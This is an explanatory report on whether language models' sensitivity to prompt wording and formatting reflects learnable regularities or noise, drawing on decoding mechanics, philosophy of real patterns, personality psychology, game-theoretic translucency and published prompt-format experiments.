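# Prompt sensitivity in language models: structured regularity or unpredictable noise

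## What prompt sensitivity is and what noise would mean

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's behaviour when the prompt changes but the question or task does not. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. A model may recommend keeping a promise when the question is written in full sentences, but breaking it when the same question is written as bullet points. Researchers have found these shifts in exam questions, opinion surveys and economic games, and they disagree about what the shifts mean.

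The disagreement is about whether an observer can predict how a model's behavior will shift when the prompt changes. The shift may follow a rule that the observer could learn and apply to untried prompts, for example that bullet points make the model less scrupulous. If there is no such rule, knowing how the model acted on a hundred prompts gives little help in predicting how it will act on the next. Only in the first case has the observer found a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

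### From a context to a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, giving token $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" get scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the context and computes new probabilities for the next one.

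Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

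The context usually holds more than the user's question. Developers put a system prompt before the question, with instructions about role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin count 1,700 words in the one for Claude Opus 4. If two people type the same question into two different products, the model therefore receives different contexts. A new prompt changes what the network computes in response, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training.

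Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a model as a family of probability distributions over possible outputs, one for each possible prompt. Temperature and similar settings change these distributions, so Beckers in effect treats the same weights at two temperatures as two models. This report uses "policy" in a similar sense, to mean the mapping from each full context a model can receive to its probabilities of acting in each way. "Acting" covers whatever the researcher is counting, such as choosing option B, refusing a request or cooperating with a partner. If the act is a single token, softmax gives its probability directly. If the model first writes a page of reasoning, the probability of the act is the total probability of all the pages that end in it, which researchers estimate by running the prompt many times and counting how often the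 act occurs.

Beckers divides each step of generation into two parts. The network computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, which involves no chance, and then the program draws a token from it at random. On Beckers's account, one can find out what the model would have done with a differently worded prompt by running that prompt, as many times as one likes, because the first run has no effect on later ones. Rival accounts depend on holding the randomness of the draw fixed between the two prompts, which requires access to the sampling procedure that commercial developers do not give. Psychologists cannot run independent trials like this on one person, because someone who has just answered the formal version of a question remembers it when the casual version arrives.

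### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even with fixed weights, fixed settings and greedy decoding, which together should make the output identical every time. Anthropic warns developers of this in the documentation for its own models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the clearest demonstration. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

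The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When Thinking Machines Lab swapped in routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with them. Even so, model-serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

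Rounding can substantially change a model's score on what is nominally the same test. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with about 1 point on a second mathematics benchmark. Both nearly disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit. The outputs diverged where two candidate words were almost equally probable. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word however small its lead, so a tiny difference can change the word, and a long chain of reasoning may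 then take a completely different course.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities varied across 50 runs of each test. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for mid-range probabilities and tiny near 0 and 1, where softmax flattens out and a small change in a token's score barely changes its probability. The rounding errors behind this variation can also swap the order of two tokens with close probabilities, which a change in temperature cannot do.

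So fixed weights give a nearly fixed policy. The rounding rarely changes a probability by much, though it can change which option is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Here, "sampling noise" means both the random draw and the rounding, since both can make repeated runs of the same prompt vary.

Researchers also can no longer rely on turning off random sampling, because some models don't accept a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* page, from June 2026, lists it as unsupported on Claude Fable 5, and a user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept it. Researchers testing these models have to run each prompt repeatedly and measure the noise.

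### Four ways to change a prompt

Experiments on prompt sensitivity mostly make one of four changes.

- A paraphrase puts the same question in other words: "Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Elbe?" becomes "Of the Rhine and the Elbe, which has the greater length?"
- A formatting change leaves the words alone and alters their layout, for example by turning a paragraph into bullet points or by replacing a colon after "Answer" with a line break.
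- A change of option order lists "(A) Agree, (B) Disagree" as "(A) Disagree, (B) Agree".
- A persona or task framing surrounds the question with a role or a job. The prompt might open with "You are a retired judge", or ask for a news article whose writer has to settle the question along the way. The larger task in which a question is embedded is its deployment context.

The first three are normally meaning-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer or the decision at stake unchanged. Changes of persona or task are harder to classify. A user who asks for a retired judge's view may well want a different answer, in which case a model that gives one is following an instruction.

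### The charge of inconsistency and a reply

Trivial edits to a prompt can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, cites one experiment in which edits such as relabelling the options led models to change their answers more than 70% of the time. Such results fall short of the standard stated in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. Critics also doubt that there is anything stable to measure. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) raises this doubt about surveys of models' politics and values, whose scores are hard to interpret as lasting traits because they change with the order of the options and the phrasing of the items. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) offers some direct evidence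 of noise. On the benchmark it describes, even strong open models did far worse under their worst wording, and which wording was worst was often unpredictable.

The coarse-categories reply accepts these data but disputes the conclusion. On this view, a model looks inconsistent only because observers sort its situations too coarsely, and its policy is regular in finer categories. A shop assistant who says "sir" to older customers and uses first names with younger ones would look erratic to someone who recorded only that a customer came in. Likewise, a researcher may count "asked formally" and "asked casually" as one situation when the model responds to them differently. But if the categories can shrink to single prompts, any fixed policy counts as regular, so the reply needs a version that could turn out false. A small invented example provides one.

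### Three toy models

Suppose a researcher writes a thousand questions. Each describes a situation in which a player can either cooperate with a partner or defect, taking a private gain at the partner's expense. The researcher words every question twice, once formally and once casually, and gives both to three imaginary models.

The flat model cooperates with a probability of 50% on every question under either wording. The register model (register is the formality of language) cooperates at 90% under formal wording and 10% under casual wording, whatever the question. The patchwork model also cooperates at 90% under one wording and 10% under the other, but which wording gets 90% varies from question to question with no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each question when building the model and kept the results.

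All three models cooperate half the time overall. The register and patchwork models also have the same variance between the two wordings of a question, which is the obvious measure of sensitivity. In both, the probability of cooperating is 0.9 for one wording and 0.1 for the other. Each is 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4 squared, or 0.16.

Suppose an observer sees the full results and then has to predict each model's answer to question 1,001 in a known wording. For the register model, the observer predicts cooperation if the wording is formal and defection if it is casual, and is right 90% of the time. The first thousand questions don't help with the patchwork model, so the observer is right half the time, the same as with the flat model.

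| Toy model | Cooperation, formal | Cooperation, casual | Variance between wordings | Correct predictions on a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Register | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 90% |
| Patchwork | 90% or 10%, by question | the opposite of formal | 0.16 | 50% |

Everything unpredictable about the flat model is sampling noise. The register model has a regular wording effect, meaning that a feature of the prompt shifts its answers in a way that recurs on new questions and so can be learned. The patchwork model has an irregular wording effect, meaning that the shift is repeatable for one question and wording but doesn't help predict others. An observer who had already tested the patchwork model on a prompt could predict its next answer to that prompt with 90% accuracy, so its policy is as fixed as the register model's.

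A finding of "no pattern" depends on where the observer has looked. If the patchwork model's coin tosses turned out to track the length of the question, its effect would be regular. Any finding of irregularity in a real model is provisional for the same reason. Real models presumably mix all three kinds of variation.

### What to ask of a study

To tell whether wording affects a model's answers, a researcher needs to check whether the answers change more between wordings than they do when the same wording is repeated. If the researcher runs each of two wordings once, the register and patchwork models change their answers on 82% of questions. The flat model changes on 50%, even though wording has no effect on it. When the same wording is run twice, the flat model still changes on 50% of questions, while the other two change on only 18%. Greedy decoding can't replace this check. If a model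 has a 51% chance of cooperating under one wording and a 49% chance under the other, greedy decoding shows a complete reversal, although the probability has changed by only two percentage points.

The two models differ in whether the shift recurs across questions. Averaged over the thousand questions, formal wording raises the register model's cooperation by 80 percentage points and the patchwork model's by roughly zero. It takes a fair number of questions to see this difference, because with only five, the patchwork model's shifts would all point the same way one time in sixteen by chance.

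If the shift is regular, it should predict new cases. A researcher who searches through dozens of prompt features will probably find one that fits the questions at hand, so the researcher has to test the rule on prompts or questions that played no part in finding it, which is called held-out prediction. The size of the effect also limits how well the rule predicts. If a model cooperates 55% of the time under formal wording and 45% under casual wording on every question, the wording effect is perfectly regular, but an observer who knows the rule will still be wrong 45% of the time.

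## When a fixed policy counts as a readable disposition

The coarse-categories reply starts from something true, namely that fixed weights give a nearly fixed policy. Getting from there to a disposition takes several more steps:

1. A model with fixed weights and settings has a fixed policy, so a given context always produces the same probabilities of acting in each way.
2. If the model acts differently on two prompts, by more than sampling noise, then the two contexts differ in some feature that affects the policy.
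3. So the policy separates two situations where the observer counted one.
4. An agent that acts the same way whenever it is in the same situation, as its own policy divides situations up, has a disposition.
5. Therefore a model that looks inconsistent across prompts has a disposition, and an observer with fine enough categories would see it.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, since they follow from the definition of a policy. Premise 4 is the problem because it sets no limit on how small a situation can be.

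### A table of coin tosses

Imagine a program that stores a table with one row for every possible prompt. Its maker filled in each row by tossing a coin, writing "cooperate" for heads and "defect" for tails. The program has learned nothing, but its policy is fixed. Whenever a change in wording switches it from cooperating to defecting, the two contexts differ and have different rows in the table. Premises 1 to 3 hold, so if premise 4 is true, the program has a disposition.

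A table that assigns each prompt a response by coin toss is a fixed policy, but nobody could read it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and an observer who had copied out a billion rows would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the next one. The triviality objection is that the argument from a fixed policy applies equally to this table and to a language model, so it gives no reason to think that language models are regular in any interesting way.

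A disposition in the sense used here has to help an observer predict action in a kind of situation. A defender could still say that the table has an enormous number of dispositions, one for each prompt, but each would help only when that exact prompt came up again. It would help a company that sends a model exactly the same prompt a million times a day, for example, because the company can learn the relevant row from its own records.

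The obvious fix is to make premise 4 stricter. Perhaps an agent has a readable disposition only if someone can describe its policy more briefly than by listing its cases.

### Descriptions shorter than the data

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) worked out this test in *Real Patterns* to decide whether beliefs are real. He proposed that they are real in the way that a pattern in noisy data is real. His main illustration is a set of small pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program printed them all. It drew a row of black bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, then flipped some of the dots at random.

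Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots have flipped, a message like "bars of ten, except for dots 57 and 88" is shorter. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the full list of dots, and the bars are then no longer a pattern in the data. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself, so data contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists.

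A footnote in Dennett's paper explains why giving each picture its own name doesn't shorten the description. The single letter "F" can identify one of six pictures named A to F, but the system has to work for any picture of 900 dots, and there are so many of these that some names must be 900 bits long. Giving every prompt its own category saves nothing for the same reason.

To apply the test to the three toy models, suppose someone runs each model once on all 2,000 prompts (a thousand questions in two wordings) and wants to send a record of whether it cooperated each time. Listing the acts takes 2,000 bits. The flat model's record can't be shortened. For the register model, the sender can state the rule about formality and then list the exceptions, which are about one act in ten. With an efficient code, this takes roughly 940 bits.

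The patchwork model's record also shrinks, to about 1,680 bits, because the model answers the two wordings of a question in opposite ways 82% of the time. An observer who has seen one answer can usually predict the other, but nobody can predict the model's answer to a new question. A record can therefore contain a real pattern, by Dennett's standard, that is useless for the prediction someone wants to make.

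Language models expose a bigger gap in the test. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10¹² bits, while a list of its responses to every 20-token prompt would have 10⁹⁴ rows. The file of weights is far shorter than that list, so every language model passes the test, however erratic its behaviour. But an observer who has the file still can't look up how the model will respond to a prompt. They can find out by running the model, but then they have observed the response instead of predicting it.

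The description must therefore be short, and the observer must also be able to learn it from a manageable sample of behaviour and use it on prompts outside that sample. With both conditions, premise 4 escapes the triviality objection, because the table of coin tosses does not qualify. But the conclusion then no longer follows from the weights being fixed, and someone has to look for a rule and test whether it works.

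### What one observer finds and another misses

Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real without being readable. For example, the random-number generators built into computers are short programs whose output looks like coin tosses. If the maker of the patchwork model had used one instead of a coin, a few lines of code would describe the entire policy, but hardly anyone studying the answers would find them.

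More ordinary patterns also depend on who is looking. Dennett points out that people easily see the bars in the dot pictures, but wouldn't see them if the same data were written in hexadecimal digits, because groups of four bits don't line up with bars of ten dots. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard.

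Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data, and both patterns can be useful. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next item using a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each prediction, and both make money. In a study of prompts, Jones might use only formality, while Brown adds the length of the question, the time of day it mentions and a dozen interactions between them. Whose description is better depends on how much errors matter and how much effort a prediction is worth.

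Dennett takes this further than many readers would, holding that two descriptions could do equally well over the long run while disagreeing about important cases, and that no deeper fact would settle which was right. The philosopher James McAllister raises the related problem that data contain a great many patterns, so we need a way to decide which of them are evidence of anything. Betting on unseen data solves at least part of this problem. Many people see patterns in astrology, as Dennett notes, but they have made money only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

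So regularity depends on the observer's data and concepts. But once the observer has chosen the sample, the features to record and the method for finding rules, whether the resulting rule predicts new cases is a matter of fact. A claim that a model is "regular" is incomplete without those three choices.

This also limits what a failed search can show. Chaitin proved that no given set of axioms can establish, for any particular series, that its shortest description exceeds a certain length. In practice, researchers try only a few features, and there are always others. Suppose a rule based on formality gets 500 out of 1,000 new questions right. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the rule's true accuracy is very unlikely to be above 53 or 54%. That is good evidence against this rule, but not against rules that nobody tried. Still, the possibility of an undiscovered rule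 doesn't help anyone predict the model, and the same possibility exists for the table of coin tosses. Anyone who claims that a model has a readable disposition should therefore be able to state the rule.

### The same dispute about human character

Personality psychologists had much the same argument decades earlier. They had expected a person with more of a trait, such as conscientiousness, to show it more than other people in most situations. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb reported that 51 boys at a summer camp showed little consistency in introversion and extraversion across 21 situations. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) gathered many similar results. The correlation between people's behavior in one situation and in another seldom rose much above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that behavior in one situation accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other.

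Many psychologists responded by averaging each person's behaviour over situations, treating the situation as noise. Mischel came to favour a human version of the coarse-categories reply. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that a person has stable if-then patterns, such as reacting one way if a friend criticises her and another way if her boss does. They explained these patterns by how people interpret situations, what they expect and what they want. Two people with the same average level of aggression could then differ because one lashes out at peers and the other at adults.

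The best-known evidence comes from a 1994 study by Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright. They used records from a six-week residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, where staff had observed each child for more than 150 hours. They sorted the children's encounters into five types: a peer teasing or provoking the child, a peer making a friendly approach, and an adult praising, warning or punishing the child. For each type, they calculated how often each child reacted in a particular way, such as with verbal aggression.

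Nearly every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, and a pattern everyone shares wouldn't distinguish one child from another. So the researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same type of encounter. They divided each child's encounters into two sets, made a five-point profile from each set, and correlated the two profiles. If the variation between situations were only noise, the average correlation would be about zero. It ranged from roughly 0.2 to just under 0.5 depending on the behaviour, with verbal aggression at the upper end.

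These regularities are real but modest. Even a correlation of 0.5 means that one profile accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. A profile with five points also gives an unreliable correlation for any single child, so the averages deserve more trust than the striking individual profiles that textbooks often reproduce. The children were not typical, and few researchers can observe each person for 150 hours. In work published in 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson shifted attention back to averages. He had people record their own behaviour several times a day, and found that it varied widely from hour to hour while each person's average over a week or two was very stable.

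For language models, the most important feature of the camp study is that it tested predictions about new incidents of familiar types. The second set of encounters contained new incidents of teasing, probably with different peers and different insults, so the categories generalised across incidents, which a patchwork model could not do. But all the incidents belonged to the five types already studied, and a profile built from those types doesn't predict how the child will behave in a sixth. A researcher who gives a model the same 50 prompts twice and gets the same profile has shown even less, because a fixed table of coin-toss results would also give the same profile both times.

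### How accurately a partner must read an agent

How an agent should act may depend on whether others can read its disposition. David Gauthier used this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that self-interested people can have reason to keep their agreements. An agent is transparent if others can see exactly how it is disposed to act, and translucent if they can partly see it. Nobody thinks people are transparent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* remarks, but we predict one another often enough to count as translucent.

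Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when keeping it is more beneficial than breaking it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with partners who are likely to keep theirs. Mintoff (1993) shows in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that Gauthier's simplest argument relies on transparency. In that argument, constrained maximisers do better because they can recognise one another and cooperate, while everyone recognises straightforward maximisers and refuses to cooperate with them. If recognition is imperfect, how accurate must it be for the argument to work?

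Suppose an agent and a partner play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose also that the partner predicts the agent's choice correctly with probability p, and cooperates exactly when it predicts that the agent will cooperate.

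If the agent cooperates, it pays c, and the partner correctly predicts this with probability p and cooperates in return. The agent expects pb − c. If the agent defects, it pays nothing, and the partner cooperates only by mistake, so the agent expects (1 − p)b. Cooperating pays when

pb − c > (1 − p)b,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + c/(2b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold accuracy is 2/3. If the partner is right 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 0.3. At 60%, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.2. The threshold is lower when c is small relative to b. With b = 10 and c = 1, the partner has to be right only 55% of the time. As c approaches b, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

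The derivation assumes that the partner is equally accurate whether the agent cooperates or defects. Let h be the probability that the partner predicts cooperation when the agent cooperates, and f the probability that it predicts cooperation when the agent defects. Cooperating is then better for the agent when (h − f)b > c. A partner that always predicts cooperation is right 90% of the time about an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, which is far above the threshold. But h and f are both 1, so the agent loses nothing by defecting. An agent has a reason to cooperate because the partner would have predicted differently if the agent were going to defect.

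Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, derive an equivalent condition from the agent's beliefs. Their agent intends to cooperate and believes that the partner will cooperate with probability β. It also believes that if it switched to defecting, the partner would notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then rational if and only if αβb > c. In the notation above, h is β and f is (1 − α)β, so h − f is αβ.

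Capraro and Halpern's theory concerns what agents believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. They suggest that people are used to leaking their intentions in daily life and carry this expectation into anonymous laboratory games, where it doesn't apply. They cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, compared with 63% when they did not. A belief in translucency could explain this pattern, since leaked intentions can't affect a choice the other player has already made, but Capraro and Halpern admit that several other motives could explain it too. The experiment also did not test how well people can read each other.

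The argument also assumes that the partner cooperates whenever it predicts cooperation, although it would do better to defect and still collect b. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, makes this a central objection to Gauthier, arguing that the case for constrained maximisation works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If both sides condition their moves on each other, they may not settle on a move. Mintoff explains that two agents who will each cooperate only if they expect the other to do so can both be left waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a worse pairing, in which one player copies the other's move and the other does the opposite of the first, so no pair of moves satisfies both.

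Whether constraint is the better policy also depends on the mix of agents in the population. Gauthier's calculation for translucent agents includes the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and the chance that a constrained maximiser misreads a straightforward one and is exploited. In an example with simple payoffs, exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. If half the population are constrained maximisers, constraint is the better policy only if recognition is more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, recognition has to be more than 11 times as likely.

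The inequality compares kinds of agent, and it is controversial whether it also justifies particular acts. By the time the agent moves, the partner has usually made its prediction, and defecting saves c whatever the prediction was. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts for the sake of argument that we are too translucent to deceive others, but denies that it is always rational to act on a useful disposition. In his example, a man on a desert island keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless his companion obeys him. The companion's best protection is to become someone who ignores threats. If the bomber then forgets this and makes a threat over a coconut, ignoring it will kill them both. Parfit thinks ignoring the threat would be irrational, even though acquiring the disposition was wise. The accuracy threshold doesn't depend on whether Parfit is right, provided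 that p measures how well the partner reads the kind of agent it is facing.

### Predicting an act and predicting a rate

With b = 3 and c = 1, the register model seems to clear the threshold easily, because an observer who knows its rule predicts its answers to new questions with 90% accuracy. The flat and patchwork models fall short at 50%. The model from the previous section whose wording effect is regular but weak also falls short. An observer who knows its rule predicts its answers with 55% accuracy, which is enough only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost.

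The register model, however, cooperates on only 90% of formally worded questions, while the observer predicts cooperation on all of them. On the remaining 10%, the model gets the benefit of being predicted to cooperate without cooperating. The observer has learned how often the model cooperates under each wording, but it can't predict individual defections. Its predictions would change only if the model's rate of cooperation changed.

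How much an agent gets then depends on how the partner uses the rate. If the partner cooperates whenever it thinks cooperation is more likely than defection, the register model gets 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 per question on average under formal wording, but a model that cooperated only 51% of the time would get 2.49. With this partner, an agent does best by cooperating just over half the time. If the partner instead cooperates at the same rate as the agent, an agent that cooperates at rate x gets x(b − c) on average. That is 1.8 at 90% and 1.02 at 51%, so an agent always gets more by cooperating more.

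Rates are often easier to predict than individual acts. Dennett's test concerns the exact sequence of dots in one picture, but someone may only want to reproduce the statistics. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's piece on a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is then very easy to compress, since a coin is a good model of coin tossing. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found a similar pattern in reports of feelings that 42 people made on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be highly stable.

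The toy models come apart differently depending on which of these the observer wants to predict.

| Toy model | Single act on a new question | Rate on a new question | Average rate over many new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | right 50% of the time | exact | exact |
| Register | right 90% of the time | exact, if the wording is known | exact, if the mix of wordings is known |
| Patchwork | right 50% of the time | off by 40 percentage points | nearly exact |

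An observer who knows that the flat model has a 50% chance of cooperating on every question knows its whole policy, but still can't predict its next act. For the patchwork model, the observer's best estimate for any new question is also 50%, although the true figure is 90% or 10%. Either model is reliable enough for someone who cares only about the total over a million varied questions, but not for someone relying on a single answer. Scoring guesses about single acts won't distinguish the two models, but running one new prompt ten times usually will, because the flat model will cooperate about five times and the patchwork model about nine times or once.

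## Experiments that change formatting and wording

The first large studies of formatting and wording set out to show how much a model's score depends on choices that researchers seldom reported. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, a tool that generates alternative layouts for the same prompt. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples and a question, with labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" before the parts. FormatSpread changes the punctuation after a label, the spacing between parts, the capitalization and the numbering style, but not the words. For example, "Passage: ... Answer: ..." might become "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...".

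Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of examples in the prompt, and LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one task. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

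The spread between the best and worst formats can be sizeable even if no format is better on average, because it compares two extremes. If a fresh coin toss decided whether a model answered each of 1,000 questions correctly under each format, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of ten formats would beat the worst by about five points. Real answers are steadier than that, but a typical spread of 7.5 points could still include much question-by-question irregularity. A spread of 76 points must come mostly from the format.

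In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) mainly tested whether models rank in the same order when the instructions are paraphrased. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left roughly 200 valid paraphrases per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each paraphrase, and added 14 tasks with paraphrases that people had written. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

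### Looking for a rule

These spreads show that the prompt matters, but not whether its effect is predictable. Sclar and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on this. They changed one element of a format to get a second format, then changed one element of the second to get a third, and measured the accuracy of each on 250 examples. They did this for 300 such triples on each of 24 tasks. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps 32.4% of the time on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. The rate expected by chance is 33.3%, because three different numbers run steadily up or down in two of their six possible orders.

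Sclar and colleagues concluded that searching for a good format through small improvements is unlikely to work. Their result is also evidence against a simple rule in which each element has a fixed effect, such as a colon always adding five points and capitals always subtracting three. Under that rule, changing the punctuation would be as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, and the same would be true of changing the capitals, so the two steps would move accuracy in the same direction half the time. If both steps changed the same element, they would do so a third of the time. Fixed effects therefore predict a figure between a third and a half, and the observed figures are at the very bottom of that range. Each group has more than 3,000 triples, so the standard errors are below one percentage point.

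A rule could still exist, because noise may have hidden many small but regular effects. About three quarters of single changes moved accuracy by less than five points, and the error in measuring accuracy on 250 examples can be as large as three points. The effect of one element could also depend on the others. For example, if a colon helped only when the label was in capitals, accuracy might rise and fall irregularly from format to format even though the rule was simple.

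Some individual formatting choices helped predict accuracy, but only on some tasks. Sclar and colleagues tested the smallest LLaMA-2 model with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks, then grouped the formats by one choice at a time and compared the groups' accuracies. On 43% of tasks, at least two choices of punctuation after the label gave accuracies whose middle halves did not overlap. The same was true of numbering style (letters, digits or Roman numerals) on 45% of tasks, but of capitalization on only 3%. So on some tasks, knowing the effect of punctuation would allow a fair guess about an untested format. The guess would be much less useful for another model, because a format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, against 50% by chance.

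Mizrahi and colleagues found similar reversals when they swapped single words. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised that of the next larger version by 46. The same edit could also have opposite effects on one model. When they put quotation marks around the two words in "Which word has a greater number of letters", GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 55% to 24%. When they did the same in a request to compare two words' lengths and pick the longer, it rose from 4% to 70%. They picked these examples because the changes were large, so the examples don't show how common reversals are. Adding "Q:" to the instruction had a fairly uniform effect. Seven of the 16 open models lost at least nine points, and none gained more than four.

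Sclar and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a prompt's format from the numbers that LLaMA-2-7B computes just before it produces its first word. On all 31 tasks, the classifier picked the correct format out of ten at least 98% of the time. This fits the claim in the coarse-categories reply that a policy distinguishes prompts that an observer would group together. But the observer can't tell which of two formats will do better just from knowing that they are distinct. The size of the spread was only moderately correlated with how easily a simpler version of the classifier could tell a task's formats apart (0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five).

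### Errors in marking

Some of the apparent sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. Sclar and colleagues used two methods, exact matching and ranking. Exact matching counts an answer as right only if the model's text begins with the expected words, so "The answer is B" fails if the expected answer is "B". Ranking ignores the model's text and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability among the valid ones. Under exact matching, formats with low accuracy were often those where the model gave no valid option. The correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models.

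A format can even be better under one method and worse under the other. In one task, the model sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under ranking but lowered it from 61% to 33% under exact matching. Random guessing would get 25%, so the 4% score means that the format pushed the model towards wrong answers, perhaps by favouring one label.

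*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the reported sensitivity comes from how responses are scored. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. It compared the usual scoring methods with a judge, a second language model that read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method was a form of ranking.

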